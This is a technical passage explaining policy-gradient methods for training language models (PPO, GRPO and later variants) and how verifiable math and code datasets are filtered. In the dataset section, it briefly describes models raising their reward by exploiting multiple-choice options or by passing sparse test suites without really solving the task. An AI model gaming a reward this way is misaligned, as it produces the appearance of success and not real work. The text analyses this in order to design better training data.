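Subtracting $b$ from the reward adds the term $-b\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$ to the estimate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write out why this term averages to zero. The baseline may depend on the context $s$, but not on the token sampled there, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

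Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument holds only if the tokens are sampled from the same policy whose gradient appears in the formula, and this requirement is a problem in practice.

The variance does depend on the baseline. Summed over all the logits, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)^2\, \|\nabla \log \pi(a)\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

The second term is fixed, and the first is a parabola in $b$ with its minimum at a weighted average of the rewards, $b^* = \mathbb{E}[R\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2] / \mathbb{E}[\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2]$. In the 17 × 6 example, the variance is 0.164 without a baseline and 0.094 with the average reward, 0.25, as the baseline. The best baseline, 0.35, only reduces it to 0.088, so the plain average is good enough. A baseline above 0.70 makes the estimate noisier than using none.

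A baseline also makes failed rollouts contribute to the update. With $b = 0.25$, a sampled 92 has an advantage of −0.25, so the update lowers its probability.

Methods differ in how they get the baseline. PPO trains a second model to predict it. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) samples several answers to the same question and, for each answer, uses the average reward of the others. As Lambert notes, this keeps the estimate unbiased, because an answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline. GRPO uses the average over the whole group, including the answer itself. With $G$ answers, this multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, which shrinks it without changing its direction.

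### PPO

REINFORCE uses each rollout for one update and throws it away. Reusing it means training on text from an outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and maximizes

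$$f_t = \begin{cases} A_t \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0, \\ A_t \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage. The name for cutting the ratio off at a limit is *clipping*. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula amounts to this:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
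|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative advantage | no push | push down | push down |

PPO stops pushing a token's probability only when that probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. If other updates have moved it the wrong way, PPO still corrects it.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, using networks with two layers of 64 units and three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best setting of a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mostly because one task, a running two-legged "cheetah", scored far below a random policy. This is good evidence that reusing data needs some restraint, but such small robot controllers are very different from language models.

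At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the clipping does nothing. Developers who make only one update per batch are in effect running REINFORCE with a baseline. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

The limit is also stricter in absolute terms for rare tokens. A token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before its push stops, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Lambert points out that this can prevent a model from learning a rare but important reasoning step. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28, which helps a little.

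PPO's other half is the value model, which predicts the expected reward from each partial answer. The advantage combines its predictions with the real outcome. Without discounting, and with the final reward in place of the value after the last token, the formula is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \big(V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big).$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage relies on predicted values. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the change in predicted value across one token. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the actual reward minus a baseline. In the rollout "60 + 42 = 102" from the previous section, the token "42" has an advantage of 0.40 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.50 at $\lambda = 1$. The second figure also includes the gain from correctly writing "102" later.

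### GRPO

A value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. It also has to learn a value for every token from a reward that arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both reasons for dropping it and introduces GRPO. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

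where "std" is the standard deviation. All tokens of the answer share this advantage. The objective averages PPO's clipped term over the tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$\frac{F_1 + \dots + F_G}{G}, \qquad F_i = \frac{f_{i,1} + \dots + f_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $f_{i,t}$ is PPO's term for token $t$ of that answer, computed from the token's ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the advantage $A_i$, which all tokens in the answer share. The original objective also subtracts a KL penalty.

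GRPO was first used with a learned reward model rather than verifiable rewards. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, this model scored 64 answers to each question, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The run made only one update per batch, so the clipping in the formula had no effect.

DeepSeek's two papers define the ratio differently. *DeepSeekMath* uses a separate ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ for each token, as above. *DeepSeek-R1* prints the ratio for the whole output, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$, and does not divide by length. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the whole-output ratio passes 1.2 once the average token has become 0.02% more likely, whereas a single token's ratio passes 1.2 only once that token has become 20% more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that a low clipping limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens, which suggests that the code still worked token by token. For R1's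 first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a token could become eleven times as likely before its push stopped. The lower limit was −9, which could never apply because the ratio is always positive.

DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO by training DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the subnetworks, so 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active at a time. PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source code, did considerably worse than GRPO. With $\lambda = 1$, it did nearly as well.

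The likely reason is the length of the answers. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change in value 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so the early tokens depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the real outcome counts in full for every token. DeepSeek argues that these predictions are especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The comparison covers one fairly small model on one kind of task. It supports choosing GRPO because it needs less compute and has fewer settings to tune, but gives little reason to think GRPO learns better than a well-tuned PPO.

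### One update worked in full

The earlier model gives 102, 92 and 112 the probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. If it writes the four answers 102, 92, 92 and 112, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. So the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

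The advantages add up to zero, so the $-\pi(v)$ terms in the logit formula cancel across the group. What remains for each logit is the sum of the advantages of the answers that used that token, divided by four. A step of size 1 on the logits then gives:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.25 | +0.43 | 0.39 |
| 92 | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.38 |
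| 112 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

Multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to the change in its logit gives 0.385, 0.375 and 0.216, and dividing these by their total of 0.977 gives the last column.

If training now used the same four answers again, clipping would prevent any further push on 102 and 92, because their ratios, 1.58 and 0.77, are past their limits. Only 112, with a ratio of 0.89, is still within its limit, so the second update would only push 112 to be less likely.

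The sample in this example happened to match the model's probabilities exactly. If the sample is instead 102, 92, 92 and 92, the probability of 102 rises to 0.40 and that of 92 falls to 0.34, but the probability of 112 also rises, from 0.25 to 0.26, even though 112 is as wrong as 92. No rollout contained 112, so the update didn't push its probability down, and it gained part of what 92 lost.

A real step is also much smaller and less direct. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of one millionth. Each step changes the network's parameters, which changes the logits in every context at once.

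### Groups without a signal

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update unless the objective has another term, such as a KL penalty. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

With a success rate of $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

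| Success rate | No signal with 16 rollouts | No signal with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.003% | practically never |

The table's percentages also apply with right and wrong swapped. At a success rate of 99%, 85% of groups with 16 rollouts are all right. Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore often contribute nothing to training, and a dataset that suits a model at the start of a run suits it less as the model improves. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts for each. If the model had solved every question 1% of the time, fewer than five of the 32 would have contributed on average.

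DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes this rule as a constraint on the objective, requiring the number of right answers to be above zero and below $G$. This keeps the batch size steady but does not reduce the compute that hard questions need. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 108 rollouts on average to get one usable group of 16.

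Keeping only mixed groups also distorts the estimated advantages, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves. For the 1% question, the groups that survive the filter have an average success rate of 6.7%, because each contains at least one right answer. A wrong answer in these groups therefore gets −0.067 on average before any division, when its true advantage is −0.01. The paper also shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it. However, the discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway, so leaving them out makes the average update on a given question larger but does not change its direction.

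### One mark for every token

Suppose one of the rollouts reads "60 + 42 = 92". Only the sum is wrong, but GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage. Likewise, when the final answer is right, GRPO reinforces any detours or errors the model recovered from.

As the previous section noted, such errors average out over many rollouts, and its table of values for this example shows how. The success rate is 0.25 overall and 0.90 after "60 + 42", so rollouts containing the token "42" there have an average undivided advantage of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. But the average over all rollouts that begin "60 +" is already 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. This part is shared by every continuation of "60 +", so it has no effect on the average update, for the same reason that baselines are harmless. Subtracting it leaves 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, which is the true advantage of "42".

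This takes many rollouts, but a question gets perhaps 16 per step, and most contexts in a long chain of thought occur in only one of them. The problem is slightly smaller because the probabilities of tokens the model was sure of hardly change.

One remedy is to mark each reasoning step too. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model, a model trained to judge reasoning, scores each step. Each token then gets the sum of the normalized scores for all steps that end at or after it. This requires a learned reward model, which verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid. Other researchers keep the single mark but credit only selected tokens, as a later section describes.

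### Dividing by length

Liu and colleagues noticed that GRPO divides each answer's sum over tokens by the answer's length, $|y_i|$, although the policy gradient has no such division. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. After the division, each token of the short answer gets −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058. The update therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among right answers, it favors short ones, because it pushes each of their tokens up more.

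This would make wrong answers grow longer during training for no good reason, and many people took growing length as a sign that R1-Zero was learning to think. Liu and colleagues also found this division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length.

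Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and also drops the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with each version. In both runs, answer length and reward rose together at first. Under GRPO the answers kept getting longer after the improvement in reward had slowed, but under Dr. GRPO they did not. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

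The experiment is convincing evidence of the bias. It does not show that all growth in length is an artifact, since Dr. GRPO's answers also got longer while the model was improving. It also does not establish what happened in R1-Zero, whose published objective does not divide by length.

DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Lambert gives an example with one answer of four tokens and another of seven. Under GRPO, each token of the short answer counts 1.75 times as much as each token of the long one. Under DAPO and Dr. GRPO, all tokens count the same, so long answers have more influence overall. He recommends choosing by what works in a given setup, partly because splitting a batch into several parts can change the weighting again.

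### Dividing by the standard deviation

The second part of the correction is more controversial. In a group of eight with seven right answers and one wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. In a group split four to four, every advantage is 1 or −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that the formula responds most strongly to questions where nearly all the answers get the same mark, and much more weakly to those where the marks are evenly split.

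That is true of the one odd answer but not of the group as a whole. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a group's right-or-wrong rewards, and let $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over its right and wrong answers. Leaving aside clipping and length, a little algebra gives

$$\text{GRPO:}\ \ \sigma\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad \text{without the division:}\ \ \sigma^2\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}).$$

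*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the three methods in terms of this quantity. GRPO weights a group by $\sigma$, Dr. GRPO weights it by $\sigma^2$, and DAPO discards groups in which $\sigma$ is zero. For the four-to-four group, $\sigma$ is 0.50 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. For the seven-to-one group, they are 0.33 and 0.11. The four-to-four group therefore gets 1.5 times as much weight as the seven-to-one group under GRPO, and 2.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

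With large groups, the division changes GRPO's goal from maximizing the average success rate $p$ to maximizing the average of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$, a result that the paper credits to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising one question's success rate from 1% to 2% adds about four times as much to the new goal as raising another's from 50% to 51%. Under the original goal, both add the same amount.

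Whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. Lambert objects to dropping the division because it gives less weight to a group with a single right answer, which may hold the most useful lesson in the batch. There is little direct evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised scores by 0.06 on average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the task was to express uncertainty faithfully, which may have little in common with competition math. For hard questions with few right answers, the case for Dr. GRPO's second change is much weaker than the case for its first.

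### One ratio for the whole answer

The probability ratios cause a separate problem. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, another paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call GRPO's objective "ill-posed". A probability ratio corrects for outdated samples only on average over many samples, but each ratio in GRPO is based on a single token from a single context, so they argue that it adds noise that builds up over long answers. Because the reward applies to the whole answer, they think the correction should too.

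Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per answer and takes the $|y_i|$-th root to keep it in a manageable range:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It stays close to 1, so its limits have to be very tight. They are 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO in the same experiments. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, these limits allow the probability of the whole answer to fall by about 26% or rise by about 49%. If the ratio passes a limit in the intended direction, the whole answer drops out of the update.

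When training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four updates per batch, GSPO improved faster than GRPO with the same compute, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models. After one update, about 10% of the experts processing a given rollout had changed, so the probabilities of single tokens fluctuated. GRPO converged properly only when the program recorded which experts were chosen before the update and used them again. GSPO did not need this because the fluctuations largely cancel over a whole answer.

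The new ratio may not explain the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model with GSPO's clipping, once with the ratio as a weight and once without it, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The benefit may instead come from discarding answers that have drifted too far. The Qwen team's other analysis, described in the previous section, is also less critical of token ratios, which it treats as a good approximation while the two policies are close.

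GRPO's token ratios record how much each token's probability has changed since sampling, not how much credit it deserves, and both GRPO and GSPO give all tokens in a response the same advantage. This undercuts another objection to GSPO, made in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), that using one ratio for all tokens obscures which of them deserve credit. A better objection is that GSPO keeps both of the divisions that Liu and colleagues criticize, by $|y_i|$ in its gradient and by the standard deviation in its advantages.

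### When sampling and training software disagree

Even with a single update per batch, the rollouts do not come from exactly the policy being trained. Sampling programs, such as vLLM, and training programs, such as FSDP or Megatron, compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. They differ in numerical precision, low-level routines and how they split the work among processors. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations affects the last digits. In many setups the parameters differ too, because the sampling machines are still generating long answers when the training machines update the parameters.

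This breaks the proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Let $q$ be the sampling program's probabilities in some context and $\pi$ the training program's. The average of $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ over tokens drawn from $q$ is no longer zero. Its component for the logit of a token $v$ is $q(v) - \pi(v)$. If the sampling program gives the token 102 a probability of 0.27 and the training program gives it 0.25, that component is 0.02. Training multiplies this difference by the average advantage in that context. Regardless of which token was the better choice, this pulls the model toward the sampling program's probabilities where a partial answer is promising and pushes it away from them where the partial answer is unpromising.

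The standard correction is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by $\min(\pi / q,\, C)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability in training, $q$ is its probability in sampling, and the cap $C$ is often 2. A token with $\pi = 0.20$ and $q = 0.25$ gets a weight of 0.8. A token with $\pi = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$ would get a weight of 10, but the cap reduces it to 2 so that one unusual token cannot dominate the batch. Lambert lists six major open-source training frameworks that have adopted the method.

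The capped weight works alongside PPO's ratio. A well-designed program recomputes the old probabilities with the training software after sampling, so that PPO's ratio reflects only the updates since then and the capped weight handles the difference in software. Without the recomputation, a single ratio reflects both the updates and the software difference, and it differs from 1 before any training has happened. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could do without the recomputation because probabilities of whole answers are less sensitive to rounding, but they offer this as an intuition and report no test.

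*Score centering*, which Lambert takes from a 2026 paper by Marek and Ryabinin, removes the unwanted term by subtracting the average $q(v) - \pi(v)$ from each token's gradient. The push on the sampled token's logit is then $1 - q(a)$ instead of $1 - \pi(a)$, and the average push is zero again. Doing this exactly would mean storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. In practice, the sampling program saves only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the training program estimates the rest from its own probabilities. The result is still an average over the sampling program's choices, so developers can combine score centering with the capped weights. Lambert reports that many leading labs have quietly said they use score centering, but this is hard to check.

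Other methods differ mainly in what they measure and in what they do with tokens that fall outside the limits. Lambert gives these typical settings, adapted from Marek and Ryabinin:

| Method | What it limits | Range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling, CISPO | ratio for each token | 0 to 2 | use the limit as the weight |
| IcePop | ratio for each token | 0.5 to 5 | drop the token |
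| PPO | ratio for each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | drop the token if it moved in the intended direction |
| DAPO | ratio for each token | 0.8 to 1.28 | same as PPO |
| GSPO | ratio for the whole answer | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | drop the answer if it moved in the intended direction |
| DPPO | difference between the two distributions at each token | 0 to 0.2 | same as PPO |

CISPO keeps every token in the update and limits only its weight, so the model still learns from rare tokens. DPPO addresses the same problem by measuring the change in a token's probability as a difference instead of a ratio. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is a tenfold change in ratio but a difference of only 0.009, which is well within the limit.

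Song and colleagues compared several of these methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, making eight updates per batch and changing only the update rule. Peak average accuracy on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 was 39.5% for GRPO with a raised upper limit, 43.5% for GSPO, 46.4% for DPPO and 47.4% for CISPO. Their own method, Bellman Policy Optimization, reached 50.5%. It replaces the ratio of a token's probabilities with a ratio of the probabilities of *not* choosing it, which stays close to 1 for rare tokens. Researchers tend to tune their own method best, so the order of the other four is probably more informative than the new method's lead. The rollouts were also unusually stale by the last of the eight updates, and the gaps could well be smaller with only one update per batch.

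## Dataset reports: finding and writing questions with one right answer

The update rules take the verifier's mark as given, so training needs questions that a program can mark correctly. Most existing questions don't qualify. A usable question has one correct answer, a correct reference answer, and an answer format that a program can extract and compare. The answer should also be hard to guess, and the model should get it right on some attempts but not all, since a group of identical marks teaches it nothing. Each invented question below fails one of these conditions.

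| Condition | Question that fails it | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Which number has the square 49? (7 and −7 both do) | Which positive number has the square 49? |
| Correct reference answer | What is 17 × 6? Stored answer: 92 | The same question. Stored answer: 102 |
| Answer a program can compare | Prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². | What do the first 50 odd numbers add up to? (2,500) |
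| Hard to guess | Is 9,991 a prime number? | What is the largest prime factor of 9,991? (103) |
| Sometimes solved | What is 17 × 6?, for a model that always gets it right | What is the remainder when 17<sup>6</sup> is divided by 100? (69) |

Rewriting a proof question to have a numeric answer can change what it tests. For example, a model asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers can reach 2,500 by noticing that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are all squares, without knowing why the pattern holds. A wrong reference answer is worse than a missing one. If the stored answer to a multiplication question is 92 but the correct product is 102, training rewards the wrong answer and makes rollouts that reach 102 less likely.

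### What DeepSeek-R1 trained on

The data table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists four kinds of question with checkable answers:

| Kind | Prompts | What the model has to produce | How the program marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26K | a number, expression or equation | compares it with the reference answer |
| Code | 17K | a program or a corrected one | runs tests |
| Science | 22K | one of four to eight options | compares the option |
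| Logic | 15K | an option or a number | compares it with the reference answer |

The math questions come from exams and competitions, from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. The code row combines programming-contest problems with bugs from real GitHub issues. For each bug, the model gets a description of the issue, the faulty code and tests that the code fails. According to the text, there are 17,000 contest problems and another 8,000 bug fixes, so the row may be 8,000 too low. Nearly half of the science questions are about chemistry, and fewer than a sixth are about physics. The logic row mixes brain teasers from the web with generated puzzles such as ciphers.

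All of the science questions and some of the logic questions are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark but also easy to guess. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 12.5% of the time with eight. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. With that many samples, random guessing would produce at least one right answer for 99% of questions with four options, 88% of those with eight, and 1.6% of those whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

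*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) rejects multiple-choice questions because a lucky guess rewards faulty reasoning, as in STaR. The effect of pure guessing mostly averages out over many rollouts, because a guess is equally likely to be right after good or bad reasoning. Reasoning that exploits the options is probably the bigger problem. A model that rules out two of four options because they have the wrong units raises its success rate from 25% to 50% without solving the problem, and training reinforces the trick.

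Some developers directly filter out questions that models can guess. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes a training set that excludes any question small models got right at least once in eight tries without a chain of thought. This filter would remove 90% of four-option questions and 66% of eight-option ones even if the models guessed at random.

### Filtering the open math datasets

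GSM8K and MATH, both from 2021, were long the standard sources. GSM8K has about 8,000 grade-school word problems for training, and MATH has 12,000 competition problems in the version that Albalak and colleagues used. To get a larger set, they combined both with seven other sources, the largest being 276,554 problems from Chinese school exams, for a total of 643,374 candidates.

Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts, 40,509 proofs and 27,952 near-duplicates, with some overlap. To find the first three kinds, they combined a search for text patterns with a prompt to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and revised both until they caught over 98% of the unwanted questions. For sources whose reference answers they had extracted themselves, they also had two Llama models attempt each question, the smaller one 64 times and the larger one five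 to eight times. They dropped the question if no attempt matched the reference answer.

About 204,000 of the original questions survived, or 32%. Albalak and colleagues then recovered some of the multiple-choice questions by having the larger Llama model rewrite them without the options. The same model checked its rewrites and accepted 88,983. The researchers kept only those that at least one of the two models could solve and that the smaller one did not solve every time, which left just over half. After the usual filters, 47,010 rewritten questions went into the final set of 251,122.

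Some flawed questions remain. One example in the *Big-Math* paper asks for both the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + … + *n*/(*n* + 1)! and its limit, but the reference answer, 1, is only the limit. A model that puts the sum, 1 − 1/(*n* + 1)!, in its answer box would get no reward.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, simplified the comparison by making every answer an integer. Their dataset, DAPO-Math-17k, has about 17,000 questions from the web and from competition sites. One of them asks for the smallest *x* that satisfies

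$$x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0,$$

with the reference answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. A program that compares expressions has to recognize many ways of writing this number. So a language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$, with integers *k*, *m* and *n*, and to ask for *k* + *m* + *n*. The new reference answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The example also contains two mistakes. First, the original reference answer was wrong. Completing the square gives $(x - 11)^2 + (y - 8)^2 = 72$, so the smallest *x* is $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$. The new answer is right by luck, because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19. Second, the rewritten question has several correct answers. Since $6\sqrt{2} = 3\sqrt{8}$, 11 + 3 + 8 = 22 is as valid as 19. The question should have asked for the smallest possible *n*. Integer answers are easy to compare, but they can hide an error in the source, and the rewriting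 can add a new one.

He, Liang and colleagues (2025) rejected a much larger share of their candidates for *DeepMath-103K*. They wanted harder and less familiar problems, so they took most candidates from discussions on the forum Math StackExchange. They started with 2,869,000 raw questions and removed those that resembled benchmark questions. GPT-4o then rated the difficulty of each remaining question six times, and the team kept those with an average of at least 5 on a scale used for competition problems. GPT-4o also discarded questions without a checkable answer and rewrote chatty posts as proper questions. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 solved each question three times, and the team kept a question only if all three answers matched each other and the answer in the source, where there was one. This left 95,000 questions, to which they added 8,000 easier ones from another dataset. The whole process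 took $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 GPU hours.

Requiring three matching answers protects against wrong reference answers but removes a larger share of hard questions than easy ones. If R1 solves a question 90% of the time, all three attempts are right 73% of the time. If it solves the question half the time, all three are right only 12.5% of the time. And if the source gives no answer and R1 makes the same mistake all three times, the question is kept with a wrong reference answer. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a less strict test, in which the most common answer from up to eight R1 attempts has to match the reference answer. That test and a list of exclusions left about 49,000 problems.

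The table compares these rejection rates with those of two smaller projects. *DeepVision-103K* (2026) covers math questions with pictures. Cheng and colleagues trained their tool-using models on questions from competition books and puzzle sites.

| Dataset | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 643,374 | 204,112, plus 47,010 rewritten | 32%, or 39% with rewrites |
| DeepMath-103K | 2,869,000 | 95,000, plus 8,000 from elsewhere | 3% |
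| *DeepVision-103K* | 880,000 after a first filter | 77,000, plus 26,000 visual puzzles | 9% |
| Cheng and colleagues | about 20,000 | 4,325 | 22% |

The shares depend heavily on where the counting starts, so they are a poor measure of how strict each project was.

### Many datasets, few sources

A new dataset is often a selection of existing questions. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million training questions to 20 original sources. So two training runs on differently named datasets may have used many of the same questions.

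Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, counted 1,673,514 questions in sixteen open math sets, of which 1,197,691 had distinct texts. One of the sixteen, the 2026 dataset GooseReason-0.7M, gets its size from questions made by hiding a passage of real text and generating plausible wrong alternatives to it. The hidden passage serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to write one. But a model choosing from a list can again guess correctly, and one of the alternatives may be just as good as the original.

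Xin focuses on the filter that removes training questions too close to a benchmark. Many projects convert each question to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then delete questions whose numbers are too similar to those of a benchmark question. With a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled deletions were different problems that only looked like benchmark questions. Rules that also used a language model's judgment of suspicious pairs did better, with no confirmed mistakes in six sampled deletions, though six is a very small sample. Excessive filtering lost little data, since even the 0.80 threshold removed only about 1% of all questions.

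DeepMath-103K may have lost more. In one example of overlap, He and colleagues match a question about the number of routes through a 20 × 20 grid with a benchmark question about paths through an 8 × 8 grid that change direction exactly four times. By Xin's criteria, these are different problems.

### Choosing the difficulty

GPT-4o's ratings describe how hard a problem looks, but difficulty for training depends on the model being trained. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues used solve rates instead. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model on sets that included 21,200 math, 8,600 code, 29,300 science and 11,600 logic problems. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted each problem eight or sixteen times, and they used the results to remove problems that were too easy. During training, they sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by the larger model's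 current solve rate, and stopped using any problem it had solved in every attempt.

*AceReason-Nemotron* uses the length of R1's answers as a stand-in for difficulty. It drops questions that R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens, on the assumption that they need little reasoning.

When a model never solves a question, either the question is too hard or the reference answer is wrong, and the solve rate alone doesn't show which. A solve rate of zero is also more likely with fewer attempts. A question that a model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of going unsolved in eight attempts, but only a 4% chance in 64. *Prefix Sliding* drops every question that strong models never solve. This is a reasonable precaution against wrong reference answers, but it limits the training set to questions that some existing model can already answer.

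The best selection of questions depends on the model. The smaller Llama model solved 29% of Big-Math's questions in more than 80% of attempts and 37% in fewer than 20%. Albalak and colleagues suggest dropping the hardest questions when training a weak model and the easiest when training a strong one.

Huang and colleagues tried to measure usefulness more directly. They trained a separate copy of a model on each original source, then compared which questions it got right before and after. They considered a question most useful if the model failed it before training and solved it afterward. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know than a solve rate is, but it requires a training run for every source. They also labeled each question only once, so some of the labels will be due to chance.

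### Tests for code

A coding problem needs a good set of tests hidden from the model, rather than a reference answer. The contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek made its own for 5,151 Codeforces problems and 2,504 AtCoder problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how in its discussion of fine-tuning data, but the same method would work equally well for rewards.

An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote small programs that generate test inputs. Some inputs were random, and others were large enough to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then screened the tests with old contest submissions. It removed tests as invalid if submissions known to be correct failed them. From the rest, it selected tests that exposed errors in submissions known to be wrong.

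Suppose the task is to print the largest number in a list. A common faulty program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger one. The list 3, 8, 5 does not reveal the error, but the list −4, −9 does, because the program prints 0 instead of −4. An empty list would be an invalid test because it has no largest number.

Tests still cover only a few of the possible inputs. Senghaas and colleagues run up to 15 tests per problem. A program that fails on 10% of inputs would pass 15 random tests about 21% of the time. Tests selected using wrong submissions catch more faulty programs, but mainly those with mistakes that someone has already made.

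Senghaas and colleagues check repairs to whole software projects with each project's own tests. The model can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns. It earns the reward if the relevant tests, which failed before, now pass.

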